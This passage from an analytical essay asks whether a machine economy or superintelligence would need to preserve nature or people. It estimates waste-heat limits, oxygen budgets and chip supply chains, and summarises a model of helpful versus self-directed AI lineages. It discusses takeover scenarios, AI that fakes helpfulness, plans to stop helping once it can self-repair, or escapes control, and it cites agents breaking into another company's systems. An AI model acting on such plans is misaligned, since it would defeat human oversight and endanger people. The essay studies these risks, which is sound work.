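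These calculations support Lovelock's view of the early period. A machine economy of today's size would use far less energy by leaving the forests standing than by cleaning up after their loss. But at a hundred times today's electricity use, the clean-up would take five years' supply, and an AI that cared only about its hardware might accept the 5°C of warming and skip the clean-up.

Even in the early period, the argument gives machines a reason to protect forests and plankton, but not people. The London Review of Books notes that it is not at all clear why Gaia would need humans to control the climate. Lovelock's answer, in the BBC Science Focus interview, is that humans contribute intelligence rather than metabolism, which is hard to reconcile with his view that machines will be thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are. Humans are also the species now heating the planet,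 so an AI that wanted a cool Earth might see them mainly as a problem. The Ecologist objects that AI systems seem unlikely to develop a sense of responsibility, but Lovelock's argument requires only that machines act in their own interest and have no easier way to keep the planet cool.

### What today's hardware takes from living things

Even if machines can do without nature's cooling, they might need living things for materials. Apart from the people who run the factories, these are their main links to the biosphere.

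| What hardware uses | Where life comes in | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Very pure water for making chips | Forests and wetlands filter rivers and steady their flow | Recycling, or purified seawater |
| Oxygen for burning coal and gas, which supply more than half of the world's electricity | Plants and plankton made it | Solar, wind or nuclear power |
| Carbon for smelting silicon from quartz | Wood chips, charcoal and coal | Carbon captured from the air, or smelting with electricity |
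| Plastics, resins and the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking | Oil and gas, the remains of ancient life | Chemicals made from hydrogen and carbon dioxide |
| Natural rubber, and pine resin for soldering | Living trees | Synthetic versions, already on sale |

The substitutes for what the biosphere provides mainly require energy, and none needs new science. A large chip plant, for example, uses about 40,000 tonnes of pure water a day. Desalinating that much seawater would take about 6 megawatts, and the chip plant already draws more than 100.

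Oxygen would last longest of all. The air holds so much that rotting or burning every plant and all the carbon in the soil would use up less than 0.5% of it, and rocks and volcanic gases would take millions of years to absorb the rest. This contradicts Powell's claim that oxygen would plummet if machines got rid of green plants. Gas turbines would keep working, and people would starve long before they suffocated, unless the machines removed the oxygen themselves.

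Machines might do better without oxygen and damp, which corrode metal. To test this with servers, Microsoft's Project Natick sealed 864 of them in a steel cylinder full of dry nitrogen in 2018 and sank it about 36 metres deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The company raised the cylinder two years later. By its later count, 6 of 855 submerged servers (0.7%) had failed, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in a similar group on land. If the two groups were equally reliable, at least 8 of the 14 failures would occur on land by chance only about once in 6,000 trials.

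The difference was probably real, but the test can't show what caused it. The undersea servers had nitrogen instead of air, but they also had a steady, cool temperature and nobody jostling the parts. Microsoft suspected that both the nitrogen and the absence of people helped. A cleaner test would have included a third group on land in a sealed room of nitrogen. The undersea servers were also all in one cylinder, so anything peculiar to it affected all of them.

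Even if nitrogen explains the whole improvement in Microsoft's underwater data centre, it prevented about five failures per hundred servers over two years. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it no longer had any data centres underwater. The nitrogen was sealed inside a container, and fish swam in the water outside. A machine that works better without oxygen can be kept in a sealed container, which takes far fewer resources than changing a planet's atmosphere.

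### Would machines drift towards a lethal planet?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, reaches the opposite conclusion to Lovelock. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk, has restated Landry's argument for a wider audience. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. The argument concerns machinery that can maintain, replace and extend itself without human help.

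1. The parts of such machinery affect their surroundings in countless physical ways, and no control system can track and correct more than some of these effects.
2. Some of the uncorrected effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or to multiply. Those parts become more common, whatever goals the AI has.
3. The conditions that favour artificial parts lie outside what organic life can stand. Chip plants need extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and finished hardware does best where it is cold, dry and low in oxygen.
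4. Over time, therefore, the machinery changes the Earth in ways that suit its parts and kill people.

This goes further than the worry that selfish AIs will outgrow restrained ones. An AI can copy its goals exactly into its successors, but Landry and Ellen think that doesn't help, because the selection acts on side effects of the hardware that its goals don't cover.

One objection is that the machines could leave Earth, since the rest of the solar system is already cold, dry and airless. Ellen replies that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population doesn't decide things as a group. Some machines might go, but leaving takes a lot of resources, and the ones that stayed would have Earth's factories and materials to multiply with. Even if only a few stayed, their effects would keep building up.

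Critics also argue that designers could build restraint into machines, since people often resist dangerous incentives and whole societies maintain prohibitions for generations. One critic asked why we can toilet-train a toddler but could not get a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answers that toddlers depend on their parents and that evolution favoured children who listened to them, whereas self-sufficient machines would not depend on us and could harm us without harming themselves. A toddler's accidents also do little damage, while those of a machine population could spread over the planet.

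Ellen is right that the cases differ, but that removes only one source of restraint, and designers may still be able to supply another. The first step is also stronger than it needs to be. A control system can keep people alive by holding a fairly short list of things within bounds, such as temperature, oxygen and the most common poisons, without correcting every side effect of every part. These things are easy to measure. Lovelock detected CFCs in the air at well below one part in a billion with a device he had built himself.

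The second step has a weakness similar to Daisyworld's. Selection favours a part that improves its own surroundings, for example by enclosing itself in a sealed box of nitrogen. A part that stripped oxygen from the whole atmosphere would use its own energy to help every rival as well, so selection would work against it. For selection alone to make the planet lethal, changes that benefit individual parts would have to add up to conditions that harm people everywhere, and step 3 does not establish that they would.

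Waste is different because it can harm other life without being selected for. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product that poisoned much of the life around them. Over hundreds of millions of years, the oxygen drove older microbes into mud and deep water. The bacteria that produced it gained little from the poisoning, but they could tolerate it, so their numbers did not fall as it got worse. A machine economy that ran as well in dirty air as in clean would likewise not shrink as its pollution got worse, and at the growth rates of present data centres it could foul the air in decades.

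## Waste heat and changes to the air

A machine economy could make the Earth unliveable without competing for anything people need. Ecologists call this kind of harm amensalism, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues in a podcast interview (The Great Simplification, *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025) that most goals are easier to reach in a transformed world. He adds that most transformations would kill people, because they can live only in a narrow range of conditions. *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (Torres, 2022) applies the same reasoning to every other species and concludes that superintelligence is an environmental risk.

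How much industry it would take can be calculated from physics, and heat is the easiest part. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

### The heat balance of a planet

Sunlight arrives at about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area $\pi R^2$, but its surface area is $4\pi R^2$, so the average over the whole surface is a quarter of 1,360, or 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this, and the Earth absorbs the other 238 watts.

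A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which is the Stefan-Boltzmann law. The planet warms or cools until it radiates as much as it takes in:

$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\sigma T^4$$

- $S$ is the strength of sunlight and $A$ the share that the planet reflects.
- $Q$ is the heat that industry adds, in watts per square metre of the whole Earth.
- $T$ is the average surface temperature in kelvin.
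- $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$.
- $\tau$ is the share of the surface's radiation that, in effect, gets out through the air.

With no greenhouse gases ($\tau = 1$) and no industry, $T$ would be about 254 kelvin, or −19°C. The real average is about 15°C (288 kelvin), which means that $\tau$ is about 0.61. Dividing the equation with industry by the one without it gives

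$$T = 288\left(1+\frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4}$$

People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). That is 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. By the formula, it warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The extra greenhouse gases in the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters today outside large cities.

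Waste heat grows as fast as energy use. An added 100 watts per square metre would warm the Earth by about 26 degrees, or 23 if the greenhouse effect adds a fixed number of degrees instead of rising in proportion to the rest of the Earth's temperature. That is 2,500 times today's waste heat, but only about 11 doublings away. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned of this in 1969, calculating that at the growth rates of the time, human heat would be comparable to the heat from the sun in less than two hundred years.

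The formula leaves out feedbacks, most of which add to the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The formula gives 1.2 degrees of warming for the 4 watts that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, but climate scientists' best estimate is about 3. If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, a given amount of warming takes only about 40% of the heat that the formula gives, so it arrives about 1.3 doublings of waste heat sooner.

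### Why the source of the power matters

The sunlight a solar panel absorbs produces as much heat as it would if the ground had absorbed it, even if some of the energy powers a computer first. A panel therefore adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers.

Solar panels add heat when they absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate this extra heat for an ideal panel that is perfectly black and turns all the light it absorbs into power. On ground that reflects 30% of sunlight, the extra heat is 30% of the power. Real panels add more heat per watt of electricity because they convert only about a fifth of the light. In a sunny region that averages 200 watts per square metre, a panel that reflects 10% and stands on a wheat field that reflects 20% would add 20 watts of heat for 40 watts of electricity. On pale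 desert sand that reflects 35%, it would add 50 watts of heat for the same 40 watts of electricity.

Even so, solar power on the ground can't heat the planet very much, because there isn't enough land. Panels on all the world's farmland, spaced as in a solar farm, would add about half a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface and warm it by less than 0.2 degrees before feedbacks. People would starve from the loss of farmland while the climate was still much like today's. Absorbing more sunlight could add at most the 102 watts per square metre that the Earth now reflects, and panels on the ground could capture only a small part of that, since clouds reflect most of it.

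Fusion, fission and fossil fuels have no such ceiling. They release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms or rock, and all of it becomes additional heat. A fission plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so it adds about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. Power beamed down from solar panels in orbit also becomes additional heat if the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. The compact sources that would spare farmland are therefore also the ones that could overheat the planet.

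### How long growth could continue

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam studied how long a technological species can keep growing before its planet becomes uninhabitable. They assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage every year and that nearly all of it turns into heat. They identify three dangerous levels of warming. Simulations suggest that at about 6 degrees, extinctions would spread from species to species until most biodiversity collapsed. At about 12 degrees, heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, the upper air would become so moist that the planet would steadily lose its water to space.

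The table applies the formula to these levels and two others. It starts from the 0.04 watts of today and leaves out feedbacks.

| Warming | Added heat (W/m²) | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 20 | 9.0 | 315 | 42 |
| 12°C | 42 | 10.0 | 350 | 46 |
| 26°C | 100 | 11.3 | 395 | 52 |
| 42°C | 172 | 12.1 | 420 | 56 |
| 85°C (average of 100°C) | 430 | 13.4 | 470 | 62 |

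The 2% column uses roughly the average growth rate of world energy use since 1800. Nachtrieb and Smith, who work at MIT's business school and the space company Blue Origin, take the 15% rate from the recent growth of data centres and argue that AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. The times in the last column are too short as forecasts, because data centres still use only a small part of the world's energy. If data centres kept growing at 15% a year while other energy use stayed constant, they would need about 17.5 doublings, or 80 years, to warm the Earth by 6 degrees.

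Balbi and Lingam's main conclusion is that habitable conditions would end within about 1,000 years if energy use grew 1% a year. They count from around 1800, so two centuries of that period have already passed. At 2% growth, warming would reach 6 degrees around 2290.

They also reach a similar limit by calculating how long waste heat would take to push a planet from the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone to the hot inner edge. This calculation seems wrong. The most power they allow works out at 0.6 to 2 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by less than one degree according to the formula above. For a star like the sun, the gap between the two edges is at least 900 watts per square metre, so they probably made a mistake with units. With 900 watts, their equation gives about 1,350 years at 1% growth instead of under 1,000. The error has a limited effect on the timescale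 because exponential growth makes up a factor of several hundred in a few doublings.

The simple model can be checked against more detailed ones over shorter periods. For the heavily industrial regions of the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 degrees of warming from waste heat, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in climate simulations. Its estimate is lower, as expected for a model without feedbacks.

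### What heat does to people

The human body produces about 100 watts of heat, which it has to shed. When the air is hotter than skin, about 35°C, only the evaporation of sweat can do that, and humid air slows evaporation. Physiologists therefore measure heat stress using the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. It equals the air temperature at 100% humidity and is lower in drier air. Once it reaches 35°C, even a naked person sitting in the shade in front of a fan can't cool down, and dies within hours.

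That limit is theoretical, and the practical one is lower. In a heat chamber at Pennsylvania State University, the core temperature of healthy young volunteers doing light activity began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hot, dry air. Older people would be at risk at lower temperatures. The hottest humid places, around the Persian Gulf and in the Indus valley, already exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C for a few hours at a time.

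In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some places would begin to pass the 35°C limit at about 7 degrees of global warming, and that most of the land where people now live would pass it at 11 or 12 degrees. Balbi and Lingam's second level comes from this calculation. On the table's figures, most inhabited land would be lost at about the tenth doubling, or between the eighth and ninth with feedbacks.

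People could stay indoors with air conditioning, as many already do in the Gulf in August, but they can't air-condition wheat fields. Maize pollen dies in the upper thirties Celsius, and cattle suffer heat stress before people do. Food production would probably fail first, around the 6-degree mark or earlier.

### Could fusion plants boil the oceans?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that builds so many fusion plants that the oceans boil. In the retelling by The Spectator's reviewer, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour and the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can stand.

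The claim depends on fusion. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Live Science that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would not come close to boiling the oceans. All the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would release enough heat to warm the oceans by about 0.1 degrees, though the carbon dioxide would warm them much more. But seawater also contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate its energy at 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to evaporate all the oceans about 4,000 times. An economy running on deuterium would reach the heat limit long before it ran short of fuel.

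The formula gives 430 watts of waste heat per square metre for an average temperature of 100°C, which is nearly twice what the Earth absorbs from the sun and about 11,000 times present energy use. This overstates what is needed, because the formula keeps $\tau$ fixed. As the oceans warm, water vapour blocks more of the outgoing radiation, and a planet with plenty of liquid water can't radiate much more than about 300 watts per square metre however hot its surface gets. The Earth already has to radiate 238 to balance the sunlight it absorbs. If industry added more than about 60, the planet couldn't radiate all the heat away, and the surface would keep heating until the oceans had turned to steam. Sixty watts per square metre is about 1,500 times present energy use, or ten and a half doublings.

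Heating and evaporating the oceans is physically possible, but it would require about $3.7 \times 10^{27}$ joules, which would take some 600 years to supply even at 430 watts per square meter. The land would become lethal within a small fraction of that time.

The engineering is more doubtful than the physics. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant of any size, and tiny ones would be especially difficult because a small volume of hot gas cools faster than a large one. The easiest fusion reactions also release neutrons that take around a metre of shielding to stop. A superintelligence might solve these problems, or it might build large plants, which would do the same damage. The argument doesn't need the plants to copy themselves every hour. If they doubled in number every year, they would get from today's total energy use to 60 watts per square metre in under 11 years.

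### Would the oxygen run out?

The death of all plants would barely reduce the oxygen in the air. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, far more than anything else people or machines might burn would use up.

| What uses oxygen | Billion tonnes | Share of the oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|
| All human breathing for a year | 2.5 | 0.0002% |
| Burning fossil fuels for a year | 38 | 0.003% |
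| Burning every living thing | 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Burning every living thing and all the dead matter in soil | 5,300 | 0.4% |
| Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory | 49,000 | 4% |

The last row uses the fact that nearly every fuel releases about 13 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen it consumes. Losing 4% of the oxygen would feel like moving from the coast to a town about 350 metres up. Hundreds of thousands of people live in La Paz, at 3,600 metres, where each breath contains about a third less oxygen than at sea level.

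Humans would lose their food supply and a livable temperature first. If all plants died tomorrow, the world's grain stores would last about four months. Burning all that fossil fuel would put about 16,000 billion tonnes of carbon into the air and warm the planet by 10 degrees or more, so the heat limits described above would apply again.

An AI could in principle deliberately remove the oxygen from the air to stop its metal from rusting. The most practical method would be to liquefy it, which takes about 200 kilowatt-hours a tonne. Liquefying all of it would take about 8,000 years with the world's present electricity supply, or about eight years with a thousand times as much, and the AI would then have to keep about a million cubic kilometres of liquid oxygen cold. Using up the oxygen by rusting fresh iron would not work, because smelting the iron from ore releases as much oxygen as the rust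 takes up. Even with the larger electricity supply, sealing the machines in nitrogen would be far easier.

Trace gases are a more serious danger than waste heat. Chip factories clean their equipment with nitrogen trifluoride, which traps heat extremely well and stays in the air for centuries. About 500 million tonnes of it, roughly the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would trap some 8 watts per square metre and, with feedbacks, warm the planet by about 6 degrees. Present emissions are only thousands of tonnes a year, because the industry is small and most of the gas breaks down in use. A machine economy a thousand times larger, without filters, could do far more harm through gases like this than through heat, since data centres using a thousand times today's electricity would add only about 0.1 watts of heat per square metre.

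### What might keep the heat down

Machines have some reason of their own to avoid an overheated planet, but it would take effect only after the heat had become deadly to people. Most inhabited land becomes lethal to humans at around 12 degrees of warming, while machines would have little trouble until perhaps 30 or 40 degrees, about two doublings of energy use later in the table. Humans who kept expanding their energy use would warm the planet in the same way, but they would feel the heat themselves at the ninth or tenth doubling.

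Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, hope that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste elsewhere. They estimate that computing the best routes for the world's large cargo ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tonnes of fuel. They propose an exchange rate between the heat that computing adds and the heat it saves. But the savings are limited, while energy use could keep growing. If AI halved all the energy people now use, energy use would reach the heat limits only one doubling later. Zhu and Zhu expect cheaper production to raise demand, and warn that a fully autonomous AI economy, free of human bottlenecks, could use up the savings and keep growing.

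*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) proposes treating AI's waste heat as a tenth planetary boundary, alongside the nine environmental limits that scientists already track, such as those on climate and fresh water. The case for doing this now is weak, because all human activity releases only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. But waste heat would suit a legal limit well, since an energy meter measures it almost directly and a satellite with a thermal camera can detect a power station that supplies a million homes. The limit would have to take effect while people could still enforce it, probably when waste heat was still many doublings below a harmful level.

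Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a species whose energy use is growing: it overheats its planet and dies out, it stops growing, or it moves its industry into space. Slower growth delays the limit, and halving the growth rate doubles the years in the table, but a species avoids the limit altogether only if the heat it adds stops growing. How much an AI would lose by growing more slowly depends on what it can get elsewhere.

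Moving the computers off the planet would keep their heat out of the Earth's energy balance. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum insulates, so an orbiting data centre can cool itself only by radiation and would need panels covering several square kilometres. At 57°C, a panel that radiates from both sides gives off about 1,200 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt would take around 0.8 square kilometres of panel. Zhu and Zhu also note that a rocket launch releases heat, which the data centre has to offset. A large methane rocket burns about 1,000 tonnes of fuel to lift 100 tonnes, and equipment that uses 100 watts per kilogram would offset that heat in only about two months. Timing is the harder problem, and Balbi and Lingam leave it open whether a growing species would get its industry into space before it overheated its planet. An economy that doubled every year would have about a decade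 to do so.

An AI that stayed on Earth could also block some of the sunlight with mirrors or dust in space. To cancel 20 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, it would have to block about 9% of incoming sunlight, which crops might tolerate. Cancelling 100 watts per square metre would require blocking 42%, which would keep the planet's average temperature the same but leave fields with little more than half their present light.

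## Dependence on human workers

A machine economy that kept doubling until it overheated the planet would need mines dug, power stations built and robots repaired, and at present people do nearly all of this work. An AI might not need bees or soil, but it needs workers such as electricians, and that may restrain it more than needing ecosystems has restrained people.

### Three ways to end a species

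In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that a superintelligent AI would probably want to keep people alive. They were responding to a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

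When one species does end another, they write, it does so in one of three ways, and none of them applied to AI in 2023:

- It takes resources that the other needs. AI wasn't competing with people for resources, because people supplied its energy, chips and cables.
- It hunts or overconsumes the other. AI couldn't physically hunt people, and it could kill them with weapons of mass destruction only if it had control of the weapons, which governments could refuse to give it.
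- It alters the climate or the other's surroundings. AI's carbon emissions were tiny, and people decide whether to build the data centres that would increase them.

Some researchers conclude that a superintelligence would presumably see that it depended on people and try to preserve them, since AI needs people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants.

An AI that needed people the way people need plants might look after only the people who were useful to it. People need plants mainly for food, not oxygen, and they have kept the food plants and cleared much of the rest.

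Richards and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous, or a drain on resources, and kill them if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and cable-laying all ran without people. But they expected this level of automation to take a long time, because robots were improving much more slowly than AI and would probably continue to. Each major step towards it would also be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Critics replied that companies and governments have strong competitive reasons to hand infrastructure over to AI, and that people whom an AI kept alive only as a resource would already have lost control of their future.

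### An AI that killed everyone today

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in a blog post that the AI would then lose too. Power stations need operators and spare parts. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and the knowledge of how to make new ones is largely held by engineers at a few companies around the world.

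Dependence on human workers would restrain an AI far more than ecosystems restrain people. An Indian farmer who poisoned vultures suffered almost none of the resulting harm, but an AI that killed its electricians would soon suffer nearly all of it. The harm might not be immediate, though. Nearly all the servers in Microsoft's undersea test ran for two years without anyone touching them, so a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could perhaps run for years. An AI with enough robots would then have roughly one processor lifetime to learn to make replacement processors.

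AI Impacts considers the obvious objections to this argument. An AI might work out chip-making by itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. To test them, it would have to run its own chip plant, which people would notice much more easily than hidden aims. It might persuade or coerce the engineers, but they live in many countries and it would need nearly all of them. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, but an AI without them would also have less reason to kill everyone.

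The weak point is the claim about testing. An AI would not have to practise in secret if companies paid for it to practise in the open, and a chip plant that needed no staff would be a great commercial success for its owners. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expects AI companies and chip-makers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. Opinions differ widely on how hard these difficulties are. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, agrees that an AI would first need robots that build robots, and names chip plants as the main difficulty, but suggests that all this might take around a year.

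### Unequal partners

The idea that machines would be kind to people because they need them goes back to "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, excerpted in *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on people as people depend on animals.

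Very unequal partners sometimes benefit each other. People could exterminate honeybees, but instead they truck hives to their orchards for pollination. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves catch more rodents when they are near the monkeys. Some people conclude that a superintelligent AI would be no more likely to attack us than a weaker one, since greater ability would make it easier to kill people but also easier to avoid them or trade with them. People and ants don't work together partly because they can't talk to each other, whereas an AI could talk to us.

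That argument shows only that greater ability doesn't determine whether the stronger party keeps the weaker one. That depends on whether the weaker party's work is worth more than the space it takes up, which can change, as Butler's example of horses shows. In 1863 people could hardly farm or travel without horses. A century later tractors and cars did the work, and most of the horses were gone. Bees are safer than horses were because nobody has yet built a cheap machine that pollinates an orchard. People differ from both animals in that many of them earn their living by building the machines that would replace them.

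### Why being needed is not enough

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turn Butler's idea into a mathematical model. Some kinds of AI in the model leave more copies than others, and Lo and Zhao calculate which kind takes over. The model does not assume that any AI reasons about its dependence on humans.

1. Copies of the same model form a lineage. They share the same internal settings and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can hit all of them together. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.
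2. Time runs in rounds of training and deployment, each lasting from three months to a year. In each round there is a probability $p$ of a failure that hits the whole lineage, such as corrupted software or a shortage of power.
3. In a normal round, a self-directed copy spends everything it earns on more copies and leaves $m$ successors. A helpful copy (Lo and Zhao say "aligned") spends a share $c$ of its earnings on a service to people and leaves only $m(1-c)$.
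4. After a failure, a copy leaves $h_A$ successors through the lineage's own repairs, plus $h_H$ more if people restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability $s$, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$.

Helping slows a lineage's growth in every normal round and benefits it only after a failure, so it works like insurance. Suppose each copy normally leaves two successors, helping reduces that number by 10%, people restore only helpful copies, and lineages can't repair themselves. After 19 normal rounds and one failure, lineages with different mixtures of helpful and unhelpful copies would have grown as follows.

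| Helpful copies in the lineage | Final size, as a multiple of the starting size |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | 99,000 |
| All | 71,000 |

In general, the helpful share that grows fastest in the long run is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left(1-s+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The bracket subtracts the protection that a lineage gets without paying, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself.

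If people restore copies without regard to behaviour ($s$ = 0.5), no helpfulness survives, however much AI depends on people. A lineage that keeps people healthy and numerous bears the whole burden, but every rival lineage benefits equally from having more people to do repairs. The same problem emptied the Newfoundland cod fishery, where a boat that caught less left more fish for the others.

The formula gives three limits, here for a helping cost of 10%.

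| Chance of a shared failure per round | Largest helpful share that can last | Targeting accuracy that people must exceed | Self-repair, relative to human repair, that ends helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% |

The accuracy column assumes no self-repair, and the last column assumes people never make mistakes. Even then, at a 2% chance of failure, a lineage that could restore a fifth as many copies as people do would gain nothing by helping. Paying for good behaviour in normal times works much better than rescue alone. A fully helpful lineage grows fastest if the extra payment helpful copies can expect covers the cost of helping. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, that takes a reward of 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings.

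### Enough help for people to survive

Some helpful behaviour may last and people may still die out. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Human numbers then hold up in the long run only if the helpful share exceeds

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

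- $\beta_+$ is the boost from helpful activity and $\beta_-$ the harm from self-directed activity.
- $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate of the human population without AI.
- $\Lambda_\infty$ is the ceiling on AI's influence as it comes to outnumber people.

If harm and benefit are equally strong and there is no ceiling, at least half of the activity must be helpful to keep the human population from shrinking. In the table above, a 2% chance of failure sustains a helpful share of at most 20%, so the human population would shrink towards zero if AI could outgrow it without human repairs.

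If AI can't repair itself at all, the outcome is different. As their numbers shrink, people become less able to restore AIs, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. With fewer AIs, there is less harm and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers then can't fall to zero, as long as AI's influence has a ceiling. In one simulation, the helpful share was 20%, below the 32% people needed, and the two populations rose and fell in turn, much as lynx and hares do. This protection doesn't depend on AIs treating people well, and it doesn't stop human numbers from falling very low.

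When AI depends partly on human workers, chance can determine how things turn out for people. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AI lineages that could partly repair themselves. In 52% of the runs, the share of helpful lineages passed the required level within ten human generations. In one run that went well for people, AI had five shared failures in the first generation, which slowed its growth while human repair capacity caught up. In one that went badly, AI had only one shared failure in that generation.

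These results depend on strong assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that copies in a lineage act independently. If all the copies acted alike, the mixture would disappear and a lineage would be either wholly helpful or wholly self-directed. They also usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever grows fastest, although in their simulations this took 12 to 45 human generations. They assume the harm to people without explaining how it happens. Nobody knows how often shared failures will occur. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random sets of values from illustrative ranges, the helpful share was large enough in 2.4% of them. With more favourable ranges, it was large enough in 99.7%.

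AI is also more independent in the model than it is now. In a normal round, a copy earns the same amount however many people are alive, even though its customers are human and people run the power station it relies on. If its earnings fell along with the human population, people would be safer than the model implies. But nothing in the model plans ahead. An AI that did could first build up its ability to repair itself and then stop helping people.

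### How the protection wears away

Lineages could also become independent without any plan. If a lineage can spend part of its earnings on its own repair capacity, its helpfulness drops suddenly to zero once that spending buys more protection per dollar than helping people does. Growth alone can have the same effect. If a fixed number of technicians serves ever more machines, each machine gets less help from them, so pleasing them is worth less. This applies to repairs that people make one machine at a time, but not to software patches, which fix every copy at once.

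People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so in the model, people who check have fewer children than those who don't and eventually die out. This process seems too slow to matter, because companies and regulators pay staff to evaluate AI rather than relying on evolution. But they have a similar incentive to stop checking. For example, a company that pays extra to buy only from well-behaved AIs bears a cost that its competitors avoid.

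Punishment keeps AIs helpful only if it is neither too weak nor too strong. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one case in ten. Genuine helpfulness then wins only if the penalty for self-directed behaviour is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Below that range, misbehaviour is more successful, and above it, faking is, because honest AIs are repeatedly penalised by mistake. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, likewise finds in simulations that both too little and too much governance can go wrong. Escape has already happened. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

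### Robots, chips and power in late 2026

How long AI would need human workers depends on machines that can do physical work. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 59% of the new robots that year. Nearly all of the 5 million robots do fixed tasks and rely on people to supply them with materials and repair them.

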